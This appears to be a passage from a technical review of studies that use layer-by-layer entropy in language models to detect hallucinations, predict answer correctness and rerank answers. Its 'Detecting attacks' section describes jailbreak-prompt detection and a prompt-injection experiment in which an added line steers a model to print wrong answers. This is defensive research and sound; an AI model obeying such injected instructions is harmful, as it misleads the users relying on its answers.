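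The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four question-answering datasets with 10,000 examples each, half of them hallucinations. They trained a separate detector for each model and dataset and tested it on a held-out fifth of the examples. The AUC averaged 0.91 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. The strongest earlier detector, which uses statistics about how each layer updates the residual stream, averaged 0.79. The entropy of the model's output, averaged over tokens, scored 0.68.

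That last figure probably understates what the final layer can offer, because it is a raw score with no training behind it. The results for Llama-3-8B give a better idea of what the other layers add:

| Dataset | Best single layer, residual stream | All layers, residual stream | All layers, all three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.73 (layer 11) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.75 (layer 12) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
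| HotpotQA | 0.86 (last layer) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.83 (last layer) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On TriviaQA, final-layer entropy alone achieved most of the performance of the full set of layers, but on HaluEval and SQuAD2 no single layer came close. Adding the attention and feed-forward entropies improved the score for every model and dataset. Giving a linear classifier three copies of the residual-stream entropies didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from having more inputs. However, in some of the paper's control experiments the same kind of detector averaged 0.87 instead of 0.91, so differences of a few points between methods may not mean much.

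No baseline uses only the length or topic of the text. This is a serious gap because the detector scores answers that someone has supplied, and an invented wrong answer may differ from a right one in length or style. In Gemma-2-9B, the most informative single layer was the second of 42 on HaluEval and the third on SQuAD2. A model has probably done little to check a fact that early in the network, which suggests that surface features of the text contribute to the score.

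The signal generalises fairly well across question-answering datasets. When the researchers trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the earlier detector. They did not test detectors on unseen models, and a detector that takes 96 inputs can't run unchanged on a model with 28 layers.

### Predicting whether the model's own answer is right

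*LLM Microscope* avoids the problem of supplied answers by studying answers the models wrote themselves. It covers six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer and position, the researchers recorded the entropy of the lens reading, the rank and log-probability of the token the model went on to write, and whether that token was among the most likely. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these measurements whether the answer was correct.

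The random forest's AUC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and 0.71 to 0.94 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The main baseline, asking the model how confident it was, did little better than guessing on MMLU, but on TriviaQA it nearly matched the random forest in Llama 3 8B (0.78 against 0.79) and Gemma 2 9B (0.74 against 0.75).

The results are ambiguous about whether the inner layers help. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the final layer and the log-probability it gave the chosen token were the most important features in every model. Yet a classifier that used only the other layers did better than one that used only the final layer, though the comparison favours the other layers because they supply dozens of times as many inputs. A more useful test would start with the final layer's features and measure how much the rest improve the prediction.

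Replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens gave no improvement in the three models where the researchers tried it. This is not very surprising, because a classifier can learn its own correction for a badly calibrated layer. Calibration matters much more for interpreting an entropy curve than for detecting errors.

Each classifier was specific to one model and one dataset, and the study leaves generalisation to other tasks for future work.

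The same study also tested whether a model's internal states indicate if a passage in the prompt is reliable. For each TriviaQA question, the researchers took a passage containing the correct answer and had a language model make a copy with a wrong answer instead. They scored each passage by measuring how similar the output vector was to the passage tokens that received the most attention, then subtracting a measure of how much the feed-forward parts changed the lens readings. The score doesn't use entropy, but the design is good because the two passages have the same topic and nearly the same length.

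On average across four models, the correct passage got the higher score in 79 per cent of cases. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct passage in only about 20 per cent of cases, far below chance, probably because models often gave both passages the same confidence and the researchers counted ties as failures. Despite this internal difference, wrong passages still misled the models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 71 per cent with no passage to 36 per cent with a wrong one.

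### What a detector might learn instead

Entropy profiles contain a lot of information unrelated to errors. Ali and colleagues used a classifier to tell, from the profile alone, which of three tasks a model was carrying out on a short story. To make it harder for the classifier to rely on particular words, they shuffled the story's words in some prompts and varied whether the instruction came before or after the story. They also had models write about various topics as a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log. The AUC for identifying the format was 0.99 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.98 in Llama-3.2-1B.

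A detector can exploit this whenever errors are more common in one task or format than in another. Suppose 80 per cent of the wrong answers in a dataset are in a chatty style, compared with 20 per cent of the right ones. A detector that perfectly recognises only the style will have an AUC of 0.80. It will have the same AUC on held-out examples, because they have the same imbalance. On a new dataset where right and wrong answers share one style, its AUC will be 0.5, and if the imbalance is reversed, it will be 0.2.

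One simple precaution is to match the right and wrong answers for task, format and length before training. Another is to train a second detector on those features alone and check how much adding entropy improves it.

### Detecting attacks

A jailbreak prompt is meant to get a model past its safety training. *What Intermediate Layers Know* tests whether entropy can distinguish such prompts from harmless ones before the model replies. Its detector takes one layer, computes the logit-lens entropy at every token of the prompt, and measures whether entropy tends to rise or fall across the prompt. One measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Another is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between entropy and token position.

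The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. The researchers paired three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones and averaged the AUC over the six pairings. The method uses no classifier, but they needed labelled examples to find the direction in which entropy typically changes for each model. Entropy fell along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, so one can't apply the detector to an unseen model without labelled prompts.

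They conclude that the signal is strongest in the middle layers and lies in the trend of entropy rather than its level. The detailed results in the appendix weaken both claims:

| Feature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% of the way up | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's τ, same layer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mean entropy, last layer probed | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
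| Highest entropy, last layer probed | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Highest entropy, first layer probed | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In Llama and Qwen, the average entropy in the last layer does nearly as well as the best trend measure. In Gemma, the highest entropy in the last layer does better than either trend measure. Kendall's τ is the most consistent across models, but someone who could read only the final output would do almost as well if they knew which feature to use for each model.

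The bottom row is the most worrying because, in Llama, the highest entropy at any token in the first layer gives an AUC of 0.93, though the model has hardly begun to process the prompt. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a token with very high entropy, so this feature partly measures length, and it also depends on which words the prompt contains. The study leaves comparisons with length, topic and perplexity for future work.

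A test with harder examples supports this suspicion. The researchers replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests in wording and subject. Average monotonicity scores fell below 0.5, to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma, so the detector tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers accept that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. The signal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b also can't come from a conflict between the prompt and safety training, because both are base models without that training.

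Researchers have used a model's layers to detect attacks since at least 2023, when Belrose and colleagues studied prompt injection in the original tuned lens paper. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model is processing. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added line telling it to print a wrong answer. They then fitted an outlier detector to the log-probabilities of the answer options at each layer, rather than to entropies. They used only normal prompts to fit it, so it couldn't memorise the attack.

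On five of the nine tasks, the AUC was 0.98 or higher. But on four of these five, the attack cut the model's accuracy to 6.5 per cent or less, so the change in its final answer might have been enough to detect the attack. A baseline that measured how unusual the middle layer's vectors were did equally well on those five tasks. Of the other four tasks, the baseline was clearly better on two and clearly worse on one.

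### Choosing answers by collapse depth

Entropy can also help to pick an answer. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) start from the observation that models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks stay uncertain until deeper layers than their base models do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, logit-lens entropy drops below 2.5 nats by layer 10 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the version with reinforcement learning, it stays above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. The researchers therefore guessed that among a base model's answers, those whose entropy drops later would more often be correct.

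They define the collapse depth of token t as the first layer where entropy is at or below a threshold, and average it over the n tokens of the answer:

dₜ = min{l : Hₗ(t) ≤ 0.25 nats}

D = (1/n) Σₜ dₜ/L

Here L is the number of layers, and the program checks only every fourth layer. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 has an entropy of about 0.25 nats. If three tokens in a 28-layer model collapse at layers 8, 20 and 28, D is 56/84, or 0.67. A token that never reaches the threshold is counted as collapsing at layer 28, so D rises with the number of tokens that are still uncertain at the output. D therefore partly measures final-layer entropy.

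Unlike Chen and colleagues' settling depth, collapse depth doesn't depend on the final prediction, so a token can collapse early onto a word that later layers replace.

To rank answers, the method combines D with the probability p that the model gives the whole answer:

S = 4 log p + 5D

Since D lies between 0 and 1, it can change S by at most 5, which is equivalent to a difference of 1.25 in log p. Collapse depth can therefore reverse the order of two answers only if their probabilities are fairly close, with one less than about 3.5 times the other.

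D predicts correctness poorly, with an AUC of about 0.6 for 16 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 17 per cent among the answers with the lowest D to 41 per cent among those with the highest, but some of this increase may reflect differences between problems rather than between answers to the same problem.

Meng and colleagues get more out of this weak signal by using it many times. Their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and uses the score to decide whether to keep the new version, with up to 160 attempts per answer. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on two mathematics tests, a programming test and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Adding collapse depth raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and test, with a median gain of about 4 percentage points over the same procedure without it. It also increased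 running time by about 9 per cent. The median gain over the best competing method, which doesn't use entropy, was only about 1 point. The standard error on a 500-question test is about 1.9 points, so most of these smaller gains, taken individually, could be due to chance.

The ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B bear on whether the inner layers matter:

| How the program chose the answer | MATH500 | DeepMind500 | GPQA |
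|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, by probability | 68.4% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Best of 16, by collapse depth | 63.2% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Best of 16, by final-layer entropy | 68.7% | 47.9% | 36.9% |
| Best of 16, by probability and collapse depth | 71.6% | 54.8% | 36.2% |
| Repeated rewriting, by probability | 74.8% | 57.4% | 38.9% |
| Repeated rewriting, by probability and collapse depth | 76.7% | 61.9% | 42.6% |

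Used alone, final-layer entropy beats collapse depth on all three tests, although Meng and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in how entropy changes with depth, not in the final layer. Collapse depth looks better only when combined with probability. They don't combine final-layer entropy with probability in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the gain needs the inner layers.

The choice of layers does matter. Checking only the first four layers gave 72.8 per cent on MATH500, worse than ignoring entropy altogether, while checking only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 gave 76.6 per cent. Entropy in the deeper layers therefore seems useful, but it may just reflect the kind of text in the answer. Chen and colleagues found that predictions of words such as "and" settle early, while predictions after "+" or "=" settle late. An answer with more calculation and less prose would therefore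 probably have a greater collapse depth, and might also be correct more often. Comparing answers with similar proportions of calculation would test this.

### Does entropy show why an answer is wrong?

Two studies link high entropy in the inner layers to opposite outcomes, which suggests that it is not a sign of a particular fault. *TriLens* associates false answers with entropy that stays high across the layers, while Meng and colleagues associate correct answers with entropy that stays high until late. Both patterns could be real, since one study mostly covers short factual answers and the other long chains of reasoning. If so, a late drop in entropy has no fixed interpretation, and a detector has to learn what it indicates for each kind of task.

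*TriLens* proposes that, in a hallucination, the attention part may carry one answer from the context while the feed-forward part recalls another from the model's weights, and that this conflict keeps entropy high. *TriLens* measured the disagreement directly, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lens readings in each layer. Adding this measure to the detector raised the AUC by only 0.001 on average. The small gain doesn't refute the proposed mechanism, because the entropies might already capture the conflict, but the detector's success isn't evidence for the mechanism.

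None of the studies that use entropy to detect errors or attacks, or to choose answers, changed the entropy inside a model to see whether its answers got better or worse. Ali and colleagues removed the layers where entropy rose or fell most and measured the effect on accuracy, but removing a layer also removes everything else it does. Of the other studies, Meng and colleagues' comes closest to a causal test, because favouring answers with a later collapse raised accuracy. But their program only selects among texts the model could already write, which would work just as well if late collapse were a by-product of careful reasoning, or simply of writing more equations.
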